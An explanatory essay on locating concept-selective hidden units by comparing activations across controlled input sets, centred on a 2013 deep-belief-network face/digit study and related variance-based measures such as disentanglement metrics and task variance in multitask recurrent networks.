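# Locating concept-selective hidden units by comparing activations across controlled input sets

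## Hidden units, selectivity and the problem of separating faces from digits

A concept-selective hidden unit is an internal element of a trained neural network whose activity depends strongly on one kind of content in the input, such as a face, a handwritten digit or a rule of grammar. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings until it performs well, but nobody assigns roles to the units, so researchers have to find out afterwards how the work is divided among them. In one family of methods, they feed the network sets of inputs that differ in a controlled way, record the activity of every unit, and look for units whose activity changes with the content.

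*Distinction between features extracted using Deep Belief Networks* (Pezeshki, Gholami and Nickabadi, 2013) sets out two simple criteria of this kind. The paper is four pages long and its experiment is small, so the assumptions behind the comparison are easy to see.

### Units, activations and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations. For an image, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses. Each element of a layer combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a single number. The elements between the input and the output are the hidden units, also called nodes, neurons or channels. The number a hidden unit produces for a given input is its activation, so a layer of 100 units yields a new set of 100 activations for each image.

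In the kind of network that Pezeshki and colleagues used, the calculation is short enough to write out. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives the probability that a hidden unit turns on as

p = σ(b + Σ vᵢwᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here vᵢ is the value of the i-th pixel, wᵢ is the weight on the connection from that pixel to the unit, and b is the unit's bias, a constant that sets how easily it turns on. The function σ maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a unit might have a bias of −1 and two incoming connections with weights 2 and 1. If both pixels are 0, the total is −1 and the activation is about 0.27. If both pixels are 1, the total is 2 and the activation is about 0.88. Learning changes the weights and biases, and a unit comes to respond to faces when its weights end up giving high totals for the patterns that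 faces produce.

Such a preference is usually called selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, say it is typically defined as how much a neuron's responses differ across classes of stimuli. One common index is the difference between a unit's mean activation on class A and its mean activation on everything else, divided by the sum of the two means. A unit that averages 0.6 on faces and 0.2 on other images scores 0.5, and a unit with equal averages scores 0.

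Averages can mislead, however. Suppose a unit stays at 0 for nineteen faces out of twenty, goes to 1 for the twentieth, and averages 0.005 on everything else. It scores 0.82 on the same index, though it misses almost every face. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this problem in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They compared several measures of selectivity using more than 700,000 images that AlexNet had classified correctly. The units with the highest selectivity scores missed many members of their favoured class, responded to many images outside it, or both. None came close to the strictest standard, which requires every member of the class to activate the unit more than every non-member. Calling a unit "selective for faces" therefore means little without specifying the measure used.

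### Response, readability and use

Suppose that a unit's activation tends to be high for faces and low for digits. Saying that the unit "represents" faces could make any of at least three claims, which need different evidence.

- **Response:** the unit's activation differs between inputs that contain a face and inputs that do not. This is a statistical statement about inputs and activations, and selectivity in the strict sense goes no further.
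- **Readability:** someone who knew only the activation could tell, with good accuracy, whether the input contained a face.
- **Use:** what the network does about faces depends on the unit, so that changing its activation would change the output in the relevant way.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, drew a similar division after comparing how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. On the loosest conception, any internal state that statistically depends on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. A more demanding conception requires the information to be in a form that some later stage could use. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple (linear) decoder cannot extract it without further processing by the visual system.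 The most demanding conception requires the state to have some causal effect downstream. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can hold highly relevant, easily decoded information and still play no part in behaviour.

When a unit's activations on faces and digits overlap, it can respond to faces without making the category readable from a single image. If it averages 0.55 on faces and 0.45 on digits, with a wide spread around both averages, a large enough sample will show that it responds more strongly to faces, but its activation on any one image predicts the category little better than chance. A category can also be readable from many units together when no single unit looks selective, because their weak signals add up. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task variables remained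 decodable from the population after the experimenters had excluded the individually selective neurons.

The gap between readability and use has caused the most trouble. Hu and colleagues report that experimenters can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, looked for the same gap in single neurons. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of the language model BERT, which represents each word with 768 activations per layer, and ranked those neurons by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and tense. Two of the rankings came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the attribute from the activations. The third compared the neurons' average activations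 between groups of words, such as singular and plural. Antverg and Belinkov then modified the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's own word predictions. The neurons that held the information only partly overlapped with those the model used. Comparing averages was not especially good at finding neurons from which a probe could read the attribute, but it was better than both probe-based rankings at finding neurons that affected the model's predictions. This result is mildly encouraging for methods that compare activations, although Antverg and Belinkov had to modify the neurons to discover it.

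How much a network relies on its selective units seems to depend on the network. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one image classifier, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and brought it nearly to zero with a loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tried. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in networks trained without labels, and disabling those units harmed recognition of the matching category. I think these results are compatible, because a network can learn to do without selective units if training discourages them, but may still depend on them if they form.

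### Networks that learn without labels

Pezeshki and colleagues studied a deep belief network, a design from 2006 that stacks several simpler networks called restricted Boltzmann machines. Each has one layer of visible units, which hold the pixels, and one layer of hidden units, which act as feature detectors. They are called restricted because connections run only between the two layers. The same weights work in both directions. The formula above uses them upward to turn pixels into hidden activations, and a symmetric formula uses them downward to turn the states of the hidden units back into pixel values, producing a picture called a reconstruction.

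Training uses this round trip and no labels for what the images show. For each training image, the procedure computes the hidden states, reconstructs the image from them, and computes the hidden states again from the reconstruction. It then strengthens the connection between a pixel and a hidden unit if the two were on together more often with the real image than with the reconstruction, and weakens it in the opposite case. Hinton admits that this rule only crudely approximates the gradient of the probability the network assigns to its training data, but it works well enough in practice.

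*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) trains a deep network one layer at a time. After training the first layer of weights, the procedure freezes it and trains a second machine on the first layer's activations as if they were data. The second layer thus learns features of features, and the process can repeat. In the finished network, top-down connections turn a state of the top layer into an image.

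This design suits a search for selective units. Every top unit gives a number between 0 and 1 for every image, so units are easy to compare. A researcher can also change some of those numbers by hand, run the network downwards and look at the picture it produces.

Researchers were looking for selective units before 2013. Neuroscientists had been reporting cells that respond to faces since the 1970s, and Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) found an artificial counterpart in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a nine-layer network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then tested each neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, trying 20 cut-offs per neuron. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, against 64.8% for always answering "no face". Choosing the best neuron on the test images inflates its score, but probably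 not by much, since the best neuron in the same network with random weights reached only 67.0%. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without images that had detectable faces, the best score fell to 72.5%.

### Which of the 100 top units carried the face?

Le and colleagues investigated whether a face detector could arise without labels, while Pezeshki and colleagues wanted to sort all the units in a layer by the information they carried. The network Pezeshki and colleagues used had four hidden layers of 2000, 1000, 500 and 100 units, so the top layer represented each image as 100 numbers. The data consisted of 10,000 photographs from the CMU PIE database, in which faces vary in pose, illumination and expression; 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST; and 5,000 faces corrupted by digit images. They framed the problem as face recognition, with the face as the subject and the digit as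 noise. They expected some of the 100 top units to carry information about the face and others to carry the side information, and they set out to identify which units did each.

Labels would have made this less pressing. If a network learns from photographs labelled with people's names, training favours features that tell people apart, and a feature that tracks the stroke of a superimposed 7 doesn't help. A deep belief network trained without labels has to model the whole image, including both the face and the 7, and nothing in its training marks either as noise. Pezeshki and colleagues cite *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), for the importance of good features. Bengio and colleagues observe that it is often difficult to know in advance which features will matter for a task, and that one set of features may have to serve several tasks with different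 needs. They recommend separating as many of the underlying factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. This keeps features available for different tasks, but someone still has to pick out the relevant ones later.

In their lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues raise the same worry that many features learned without labels will be useless for any particular classification task. They answer that the useful features will be much more useful than raw pixels. This is a good answer if the network is then trained with labels, because that training can pick out the useful features. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to sort the units directly, and expected face recognition to improve significantly if the face units could be isolated. Their evidence consists of reconstructed images, and they did not test that expectation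 with recognition scores.

The plan also requires faces and digits to be represented by different units, which is far from guaranteed. *Representation Learning* describes distributed representations, in which each concept involves many features and each feature takes part in many concepts. Such codes are efficient because 100 on-off units can distinguish up to 2¹⁰⁰ inputs if they vary independently, but only 100 if exactly one is on at a time. A network that must describe varied images in 100 numbers is therefore likely to share units between faces and digits. Pezeshki and colleagues treated this partly as an open question, since they set out to examine whether a deep belief network puts different features into distinct groups of units.

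They proposed two criteria for whether a unit represents an aspect, meaning a kind of content such as a face or a digit. Under the variance criterion, a unit represents an aspect if its activation varies strongly across a same-aspect set, a group of inputs that contain only that aspect but differ in its details. The paired-difference criterion uses relative activity, which is a unit's activation on an input with the content of interest minus its activation on a matched input without it. In this case, the two inputs were a corrupted face and the corresponding digit alone. Both criteria measure how a unit responds, so to test whether the network used the digit units, they replaced those units' values with neutral ones and checked whether the reconstructed faces came out cleaner.

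## The variance criterion: which units change across inputs of one kind

The variance criterion needs no matched pairs, only groups of inputs that share an aspect. Pezeshki and colleagues applied it to the 100 top units of their trained network in four steps:

1. Feed the network photographs that contain only faces, with no digit on top.
2. For each top unit, collect the activations on those photographs and compute their variance.
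3. Count every unit with a variance above 0.1 as a face unit.
4. Repeat the procedure with images that contain only digits, and count the units above 0.1 as digit units.

They describe the calculation in words. As a formula, for unit j and a same-aspect set A of N images x₁, ..., x_N, it is

m_j(A) = (1/N) Σₙ h_j(xₙ)

V_j(A) = (1/N) Σₙ (h_j(xₙ) − m_j(A))²

where h_j(xₙ) is the unit's activation on the n-th image and m_j(A) is its mean over the set. Suppose a unit gives 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on four faces. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.125, so it counts as a face unit. If it gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on four digits, its variance there is 0.005 and it does not count as a digit unit.

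A unit could pass both tests or neither, and Pezeshki and colleagues do not say how they treated such units. They later replace the digit units' values with neutral ones, which would also remove information about the face from any unit on both lists.

### From "activates" to "varies"

Pezeshki and colleagues assume that inputs with different aspects activate different units. They argue that if the network receives only faces, the units that represent faces should change a great deal from image to image, and the others should change less. The claim about the other units is plausible, since a unit that represents pen strokes may well stay near a resting value when no digit is present. But a unit that is active for faces need not change from one face to the next.

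Consider a unit at 0.9 for every face and 0.1 for every digit. Its activation on a single image is enough to tell the two categories apart, yet its variance is zero on both sets and it gets neither label. The reason is visible in the way variance splits. For an equal mixture of faces and digits,

total variance = ½[V(faces) + V(digits)] + ¼[m(faces) − m(digits)]².

The usual selectivity index depends on the difference of means in the last term. The variance criterion uses only the first two terms. For the unit just described, those two are zero and the last one is 0.16, so the two measures disagree completely. (A comparison of paired inputs can pick up such a unit.)

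The variance criterion misses units that are equally active for every face. This is less serious for face recognition than it seems, because such a unit can't help identify whose face it is, while a unit that distinguishes one face from another might. But the criterion counts as a "face unit" any unit that responds to something that differs between the photographs, including pose, illumination and expression. A unit that follows the direction of the light can pass as easily as one that follows the person's identity, and variance alone can't distinguish the two.

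The result therefore depends on which photographs are in the set. If they all had the same lighting, the units that vary with lighting would drop off the list. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) makes this dependence explicit for a language model trained on program code. Wilam treats a neuron's reading as a distribution over a population of inputs that the researcher chose, and asks researchers to declare which properties vary in that population and how often each value occurs. Wilam also draws the whole set of prompts twice from the same declared population and measures how far the two readings differ, which gives a noise level for every comparison. The 2013 experiment has no such check, although it would have been easy to draw two sets of faces and compare the two lists of units.

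### What a threshold of 0.1 lets through

A variance of 0.1 sounds small, but the activations in this network lie between 0 and 1, and that limits how large the variance can be. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average of h² is at most the average of h, which is m. Therefore

V = average(h²) − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m).

A unit reaches this limit only if all its activations are exactly 0 or 1. The limit is highest at m = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so meeting the threshold requires 40% of the largest variance any unit could have.

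Setting m(1 − m) equal to 0.1 gives m = (1 ± √0.6)/2, or about 0.113 and 0.887, so any unit whose mean over the faces is below 0.113 or above 0.887 fails. For example, a unit that is 1 for one face in ten and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09. It would be left off the list even if it perfectly detected profile views or one frequently photographed person.

The test is also strict between those limits. A unit whose activations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, and fails. A unit also fails if its activation is 0.2 for half the faces and 0.8 for the other half, which gives a variance of 0.09. The units that pass are nearly binary, on for a fair share of the faces and off for most of the others.

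Pezeshki and colleagues do not specify whether they recorded each unit's probability of being on or a sampled on-off state. With sampled states, the variance would equal m(1 − m), where m is the unit's mean, and the rule would only test whether m lies between 0.113 and 0.887. A unit with a probability of 0.5 for every face would then get the highest possible variance from random sampling alone, so probabilities are the better choice for this purpose. Pezeshki and colleagues also do not explain why they chose 0.1 as the threshold or report how many units passed.

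Another drawback of a fixed cut-off is that variances of 0.101 and 0.25 get the same label. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) makes this objection to counting the dimensions of a representation above a threshold, because a marginally active dimension then counts as much as a strongly active one.

Many current networks have units with no upper limit on their activations, so a figure like 0.1 has no fixed meaning for them. According to Wilam, one neuron may vary by tenths and another by tens, so a difference of 0.5 is large for the first but negligible for the second. Wilam therefore divides differences by each neuron's own spread on ordinary input, measured separately for different kinds of position in the text. Researchers who score disentangled representations had arrived at a similar solution some years earlier.

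### Holding one factor fixed, or varying one alone

That work mostly concerns variational autoencoders, or VAEs. A VAE compresses each image into a short list of numbers, often ten, and learns to rebuild the image from them. Each number is called a latent dimension and can count as a hidden unit here. Researchers test VAEs on synthetic images in which a program sets each factor of variation, such as an object's size or position, independently of the others. They call a representation disentangled if each factor changes only one dimension. The metrics below grade whole networks, but computing them involves matching dimensions to factors by measuring how much the dimensions vary.

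Higgins and colleagues proposed the first of these metrics in 2016 together with the β-VAE, a variant of the VAE. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) describe the exact procedure they used in a study of more than 14,000 trained models. They fix one factor at a single value and draw two batches of 64 images that share this value but vary randomly in everything else. They then pair the images across the batches, take the absolute difference in each latent dimension, and average the 64 differences. A linear classifier predicts from these averages which factor was fixed.

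The average size of the difference between two images' activations is a measure of spread. If the images are drawn independently from the same population, the average squared difference is exactly twice the variance, and the average absolute difference tends to rise and fall with the variance. A dimension that depends only on the fixed factor has the same value for both images, so its average difference is zero.

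Kim and Mnih (2018) showed in *Disentangling by Factorising* that a network can ignore one factor altogether and still score 100% on this metric. In their example, a β-VAE trained on images of simple shapes used three dimensions to represent horizontal position, vertical position and size, but did not represent orientation. When the experimenter fixes position or size, the corresponding dimension goes to zero. When all three are above zero, the classifier can identify orientation as the fixed factor by elimination.

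Their replacement, the FactorVAE metric, removes the classifier's freedom to do this. For a fixed factor k, it computes the variance of every dimension across a batch, divides each by that dimension's variance over the whole dataset, and keeps only the index of the smallest result:

j* = argmin_j V_j(batch with factor k fixed) / V_j(all data).

After many such batches, each dimension is assigned the factor that most often led to its selection, and the score is the share of batches in which this majority vote correctly identifies the fixed factor. With K factors, guessing would give a score of 1/K. A factor that no dimension represents now lowers the score, because no dimension reliably stops varying when the experimenter fixes that factor.

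The division is necessary because dimensions differ in scale. Suppose dimension A has a variance of 4 over all the data and 0.4 when the experimenter fixes size, and dimension B has a variance of 0.2 in both cases. Choosing the lowest raw variance would select B, although B does not respond to size. The normalised variances are 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so choosing the lowest of these correctly selects A.

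A VAE can leave a dimension unused, so that it gives almost the same value for every image. These dead dimensions need separate treatment because they have the smallest raw variance in every batch, whichever factor is fixed. Normalising does not help much, since dividing one tiny number by another gives mostly noise. Kim and Mnih remove these dimensions before the vote, and Locatello and colleagues drop any dimension whose variance over 10,000 random images is below 0.05. *ARD-VAE* (Saha and Joshi, 2025) builds a similar test into training, estimating the variance of each latent axis from the encoded data to identify the relevant ones.

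Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019) reversed the design in *Relevance Factor VAE*. They held every factor fixed except one and picked the dimension with the largest variance. The same majority vote then produced the score. On synthetic faces that differed in identity, lighting and two angles of view, all five of their models scored between 99.8% and 100% on the fixed-factor metric, but between 92.8% and 99.6% when only one factor varied. The gap was much wider on images of ovals that differed in size, rotation and position, where an ordinary VAE scored 97% on the fixed-factor metric and 53% when only one factor varied.

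Both designs are sound, even though one selects for the least variance and the other for the most. If the factors are independent, a unit's total variance V is the sum of V_k, which comes from factor k alone, V_rest, which comes from the other factors, and V_int, which comes from interactions between k and the others.

- Holding k fixed leaves, on average, V_rest + V_int.
- Varying k alone leaves, on average, V_k + V_int.

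If a dimension depends only on k, the first quantity is zero and the second is V. If it ignores k, the first is V and the second is zero. In a perfectly disentangled representation, the smallest variance in one design and the largest in the other therefore identify the same dimension. More generally, once each variance is divided by V, the two rankings can differ only because of interactions.

Kim and colleagues attribute the ordinary VAE's much worse result in the second design to redundancy, meaning that several dimensions share one factor. Exact copies would do no harm, since the majority vote can assign them all to the same factor, but dimensions that mix factors would. Suppose dimension 1 carries only the angle of view and dimension 3 only the lighting, each with a variance of 1, while dimension 2 carries both, with a variance of 2.25 from the angle and 4 from the lighting. Fixing either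 factor reduces the variance of the dimension that carries only that factor to zero, so the fixed-factor metric gives a perfect score. But dimension 2 has the highest variance when either factor varies alone, so the vote cannot distinguish the two. This example uses raw variances, as Kim and colleagues do in their written rule. With normalised variances, dimension 1 would score 1 for the angle and dimension 2 only 0.36, and the vote could distinguish the factors.

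The 2013 method resembles the design in which one factor varies. In the set of plain faces, the face changes while the digit stays fixed at "none", and a large variance counts as evidence for selecting a unit. The method differs in three ways. First, the face is a bundle of factors that change together. Second, Pezeshki and colleagues did not normalise or compare units to choose one, so the result is a list of any length instead of a single unit. Third, they varied the face only with the digit absent, so the method would miss a unit that responds to the details of a face only when a digit covers part of it.

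### Two images in one network

*Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) fills that last gap with a test in a different setting. Havasi and colleagues trained image classifiers that take two or three images at once and give a separate prediction for each. During training the images were independent random draws, so features of one image didn't help classify another. At test time they fed the same image into every slot and averaged the predictions. Averaging helps most when the predictions have different errors, so they wanted to know whether the network had divided into separate subnetworks.

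They computed two conditional variances for each pre-activation, which is the weighted sum a unit forms before applying its nonlinear function. For pre-activation a_i and images x₁ and x₂, these are

C_i(1) = average over x₂ of [variance of a_i as x₁ varies]

C_i(2) = average over x₁ of [variance of a_i as x₂ varies].

A unit in the first image's subnetwork should have a large C_i(1) and a C_i(2) near zero. Havasi and colleagues ran the test on a network with 8,190 pre-activations, trained on a standard set of small photographs. With two images, every pre-activation varied with one of them and hardly at all with the other. With three images, almost all varied mainly with a single image. The printed formula and its description differ on which image stays fixed, which swaps the names of the two subnetworks but does not affect the finding.

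The second image is always present here, and the calculation averages over its possible contents. Pezeshki and colleagues could have done the same by placing many digits on each face and many faces under each digit, then computing both variances for every top unit. A scatter plot of the two variances would have shown directly whether the units fall into two groups or many respond to both the digit and the face.

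Such a clean split would be surprising in their network, though, because training a deep belief network doesn't reward separation. Havasi and colleagues did reward it, by giving each image its own output and making the other images useless for that output. *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures* (2022) confirmed from the sizes of the weights, without using activations, that each channel in the first block of a multi-image network serves only one image. It also found that this independence makes such networks scale badly, because the number of weights available to each subnetwork shrinks with the square of the number of subnetworks. It proposed starting the subnetworks from similar weights so that they could share features.

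### Splitting the variance by its source

Some researchers still treat a unit's variance across all inputs, with no control over what changes, as a sign of its importance. *Beyond topography* (2025) reports this habit, traces it to research on shrinking networks, and computes a closely related measure, the entropy of each unit's activations over 10,000 test images. There is direct evidence that total variance is a poor guide to what a unit responds to. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) altered photographs in twelve controlled ways, including rotation, blurring, erasing a rectangle and removing the colour, and fed them to three well-known image classifiers. They then divided each unit's variance among the alterations.

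The shares they computed are Sobol indices, a standard tool for finding which inputs drive a model's output. In the notation above, the first-order index of factor k is V_k / V and its total index is (V_k + V_int) / V. With normalised variances, the FactorVAE metric selects the dimension with the highest first-order index, and the design that varies one factor selects the dimension with the highest total index.

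Kharyuk and colleagues found no connection between the units most sensitive to a single alteration and the units with high variance, even after dividing the standard deviation by the mean to put units on a common scale. For instance, one deep unit in the classifier VGG11 was strongly sensitive to erasing, but its overall variability did not stand out. They also found that the share of variance due to the class of the pictured object grew towards the output. This suggests keeping the 2013 criterion's controlled set but replacing its raw score with a comparison between the part of a unit's variance that comes from the face and the part that comes from everything else.

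Two papers from 2026 make the same kind of split in language models. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* writes the activation on the last word-piece of a prompt as a mean, plus one term for each of three variables in the prompt, plus terms for their interactions. The term for variable A is the average over all values of the other two variables, minus the mean. Since the formula applies to each coordinate separately, it can score a single hidden unit as well as a whole layer. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* uses such a decomposition to compare what a program does with the language the model writes it in. The models solved 20 programming problems in every language studied. In the middle layers, the program's function accounted for more of the variance than the programming language did, while in the early and late layers the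 reverse was true. Task variance, a unit's variance across the conditions of one task, applies the same reasoning to networks trained on many tasks.

Some of this work has moved from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of units. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a "vary-one analysis" for networks trained on sequences from several independent processes. The analysis varies one process while holding the others' sequences fixed, subtracts the mean activation for each set of fixed sequences, and finds the directions along which the remaining activations vary most. Two directions per process were enough to recover most of the structure the theory predicted. When those directions do not line up with single units, a unit-by-unit analysis would find only that many units vary a little.

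The vary-one analysis requires independent processes, so that one can change while the others stay fixed. Kim and Mnih state the same condition for their metric. Faces and digits meet it because any digit can go on any face. Ordinary text often does not, because topic, vocabulary and sentence length tend to change together, so sentences that share one aspect will vary in several others at once.

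## Task variance in networks trained on many tasks

Experimenters can vary each feature of the input separately if they design a task instead of using ordinary text. Yang and colleagues did this in 2019, when they trained a single recurrent network on 20 tasks from neuroscience. They measured how much each unit's activity varied within each task and called this score task variance. The calculation is nearly the same as the 2013 criterion, with all the trials of one task taking the place of photographs that contain only faces, although they do not present it as a development of that criterion. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo applied a finer version of the score to similar networks and worked out what some of the high-variance units compute. Both teams also removed groups of units to see which tasks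 the network then performed worse, so their work shows how well the units' variance on a task predicts whether the network uses them for it.

### One network, 20 tasks

In a recurrent network, each unit's activation depends on the current input and on the network's state a moment earlier, so the network can retain information about a stimulus after it has gone. The main network in the 2019 study had 256 recurrent units and three kinds of input. A fixation signal stayed on while the network was meant to withhold its response. Two rings, each with 32 input units, encoded directions on a circle and represented two senses, or "modalities". Twenty rule units indicated the task, with one on in each trial. The network responded by indicating a direction.

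The tasks fall into five families:

- In the three Go tasks, the correct response is the direction of the stimulus.
- In the three Anti tasks, it is the opposite direction.
- In the five decision tasks, two stimuli appear together and the network must choose the stronger one. In two of these tasks it must ignore one modality.
- In the five delayed decision tasks, the two stimuli appear one after the other, so the network has to remember the first.
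- In the four matching tasks, the network responds or waits depending on whether two successive stimuli match, either in direction or in category.

Yang and colleagues mixed all the tasks during training, and the network learned all 20.

### From variance to a profile

For unit i and task A, task variance is

TV_i(A) = average over t of { (1/J) Σⱼ [r_i(j,t) − m_i(t)]² }

where r_i(j,t) is the unit's activity at time t of trial j, and m_i(t) is its mean over all J trials at that time. The trials cover the range of possible stimuli. Yang and colleagues switched off the units' random noise for this calculation and left out the waiting period before the stimulus. Suppose there are only two trials and two moments. If a unit is at 0.2 and 0.6 on the two trials at the first moment, its variance there is 0.04. If it is at 0.5 on both trials at the second moment, its variance there is 0, so its task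 variance is 0.02.

Because the mean is subtracted separately at each moment, a unit that rises from 0 to 1 in the same way on every trial has a task variance of zero. So does a unit that switches on under one rule and stays at the same level for every stimulus. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis excludes units selective only for the rule or for time. The 2013 criterion also misses a unit that is equally active for every face.

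High task variance shows that a unit carries information that differs between trials, but not whether that information concerns the stimulus, a memory of it or the coming response. The correct response depends on the stimulus, so even a unit that only helps to produce the response will vary across trials.

Yang and colleagues divided each unit's task variances by the unit's largest one instead of applying a fixed threshold. A unit with variances of 0.04 on an Anti task, 0.01 on a Go task and 0.002 on a matching task gets the profile 1, 0.25 and 0.05. A unit with variances a hundred times larger gets the same profile, so a barely active unit can look as specialised as a strongly active one. To limit this, they dropped units whose variances totalled less than 0.001 across all tasks, and they report that the results do not depend strongly on this cut-off.

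Dividing by the maximum does not correct for differences between tasks. If a unit's activity is proportional to stimulus strength, and one task uses twice the range of strengths, the unit's variance on that task will be four times as large. Its normalized variances would be 1 and 0.25, even though it responds to the stimulus identically in both tasks. Comparing tasks therefore requires similar ranges of stimuli.

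### Comparing two tasks

Yang and colleagues compare a unit's involvement in two tasks by its fractional task variance:

FTV_i(A,B) = [TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)] / [TV_i(A) + TV_i(B)].

This has the same form as the common selectivity index, with variances in place of means. A unit with variances of 0.03 on task A and 0.01 on task B scores 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. A unit that varies only in task A scores 1, one that varies only in task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. Dividing both variances by the unit's maximum doesn't change the score, because the maximum cancels.

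Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, and each pair has a distribution of scores over the units active in at least one of the two tasks. Yang and colleagues informally sorted these distributions into five types by shape.

| Relationship | Distribution of scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Peaks near −1 and 1, with few units between | An Anti task and a simple decision |
| Inclusive | Strongly skewed, with no units specific to one of the tasks | A decision with a delay and the same decision without one |
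| Mixed | One broad peak around 0 | A simple decision and one with a second modality to ignore |
| Disjoint-equal | Peaks near −1, 0 and 1 | Two decisions that each require ignoring the other modality |
| Disjoint-mixed | Many units at the ends and a broad spread between | Responding to a category match and responding to a mismatch |

These distributions contain more information than a list of "units for task A". For example, in the inclusive case, every unit that varied in the simple decision also varied in the delayed one, which would be hard to see from two separate lists.

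### Clusters, and what happened without them

A unit's 20 normalised variances form its profile, and Yang and colleagues grouped units with similar profiles using k-means, a standard clustering method. Because k-means requires the number of clusters to be chosen in advance, they tried every number from 2 to 30 and kept the one with the highest average silhouette score. A unit's silhouette score is 1 minus the ratio of its average distance to its own cluster to its average distance to the nearest other cluster, so a unit with distances of 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.75. They report about 15 clusters for their example network, although only 12 are numbered in their plot of it.

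They then ablated one cluster at a time by setting its units' outgoing connections to zero, and measured the change in performance on every task. One cluster served the Anti tasks. Two others served decisions about the first and second modality, respectively. A fourth varied in both delayed and ordinary decisions, which suggests that the network used the same units to compare stimuli in both families. The clusters thus corresponded more to steps that several tasks share, such as reversing a direction, than to individual tasks.

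The clearest test involved the two decision tasks in which the network must ignore one modality. Yang and colleagues used fractional task variance to find units that varied almost only in the first task, almost only in the second, or about equally in both. (Their stated cut-offs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.6 fit a scale from 0 to 1, but fractional task variance runs from −1 to 1. If the cut-offs refer to the first task's share of the summed variance, they correspond to scores above 0.8, below −0.8 and between −0.2 and 0.2.) Removing the units specific to either task made the network fail at that task, while removing the shared units impaired all the decision tasks.

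The connection weights were consistent with the grouping. The units specific to the first task received strong, direction-dependent input from the first modality. The rule unit for the second task inhibited them, which explains why they were inactive in that task. The two task-specific groups also inhibited each other, and both excited the shared group. Together, the weights and the removals are much better evidence for the grouping than a variance score alone, because both could have contradicted it.

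### When clusters fail to appear

Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of setting the initial weights, four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and four strengths of a penalty on high activity. Among the networks that learned all 20 tasks, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the full range the clustering procedure allowed.

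The activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its activity, had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU, whose outputs are never negative and have no upper limit, formed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or rectified tanh, which replaces tanh's negative values with 0, had only two clusters. Two was the fewest the procedure could return, so these networks may not have been clustered at all. The comparison is also unbalanced, because the results for both kinds of tanh come entirely from networks with a more complicated, gated design. No plain recurrent network with either function learned all the tasks.

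Yang and colleagues left the cause open. Driscoll and colleagues propose that a network performs better when it keeps computations that could interfere with each other in orthogonal sets of directions. Two patterns of activity a and b are orthogonal if Σ aᵢbᵢ = 0. When no activity can be negative, every term in that sum must be zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. This restriction doesn't apply to units whose activity can be negative. For example, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet both units are active in each. Non-negative units could still vary around a shared positive baseline, but Driscoll and colleagues penalized activity in their networks, which discouraged such a baseline.

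They found similar clusters of tasks in their tanh networks, but the underlying patterns did not line up with single units, so a unit-by-unit analysis did not detect them. A network that shows few clusters in the 2019 analysis may therefore still have specialised parts.

Non-negative activity is probably not the whole explanation for separate units. Rectified tanh is never negative, so on this explanation it should favour separate units, and Driscoll and colleagues found sparse variance profiles in their networks with non-negative activation functions. But in the 2019 study, most rectified-tanh networks had the minimum number of clusters. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the two studies used different penalties, tasks and measures.

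The distribution for the two context-dependent decisions changed when Yang and colleagues taught a network its tasks one after another, using a method that protects connections important for earlier tasks. Most units now varied in both tasks, and the peaks at the ends were small. Recordings from two monkeys performing similar tasks also gave a broad distribution with a single peak. Yang and colleagues suggest that the brain may likewise have to protect older skills while learning new ones.

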